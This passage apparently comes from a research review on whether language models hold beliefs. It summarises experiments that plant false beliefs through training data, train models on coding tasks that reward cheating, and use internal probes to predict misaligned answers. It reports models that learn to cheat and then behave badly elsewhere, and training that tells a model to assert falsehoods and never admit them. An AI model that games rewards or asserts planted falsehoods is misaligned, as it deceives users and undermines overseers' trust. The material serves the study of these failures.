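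Next they trained it on coding problems that rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but this largely stops if the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable. A model that already believed this might be expected to get the same protection, but the models trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading them. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad conduct. The result is a good reason to doubt that the models held the planted belief deeply, although this inference assumes that believing something during training should have the same effect as reading it in the prompt.

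Villegas-Suarez and colleagues provide the best evidence that internal states can distinguish models that say the same thing. They chose 12 facts that the model Qwen3.6-27B knew well and trained copies of it to assert a false version of each. For every copy, they measured how much higher a probe still scored the true statement than the false one. The larger this gap, the more often the copy gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, with a fact about Pluto as the one exception.

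The results also depended on how they planted the falsehood. They produced some of the training answers by telling a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false, and others by describing a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions and descriptions before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the copies trained on answers produced with the description gave fewer misaligned answers than the copies trained on the others, and most of them represented the false claim as truer than the fact it replaced.

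An interpreter who looked only at the copies' answers about the 12 facts would have attributed the same beliefs to all of them. The probe distinguished between the copies, and the difference predicted misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But the evidence is correlational, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't alter the state that the probe measured to see whether the misaligned answers would change. And because the copies answered the unrelated questions differently, a broad enough behavioural test could have distinguished them too.

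In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The models then wrote similarly wrong answers to new questions, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the true answer the higher probability. The more wrong the training answers had been, the less well a probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. The researchers call this disagreement "internal inconsistency", which assumes all three measures reflect what the model believes. The models might instead have kept their true beliefs and learned to write false answers, in which case training changed what they were trying to do and the probe was detecting something other than belief.
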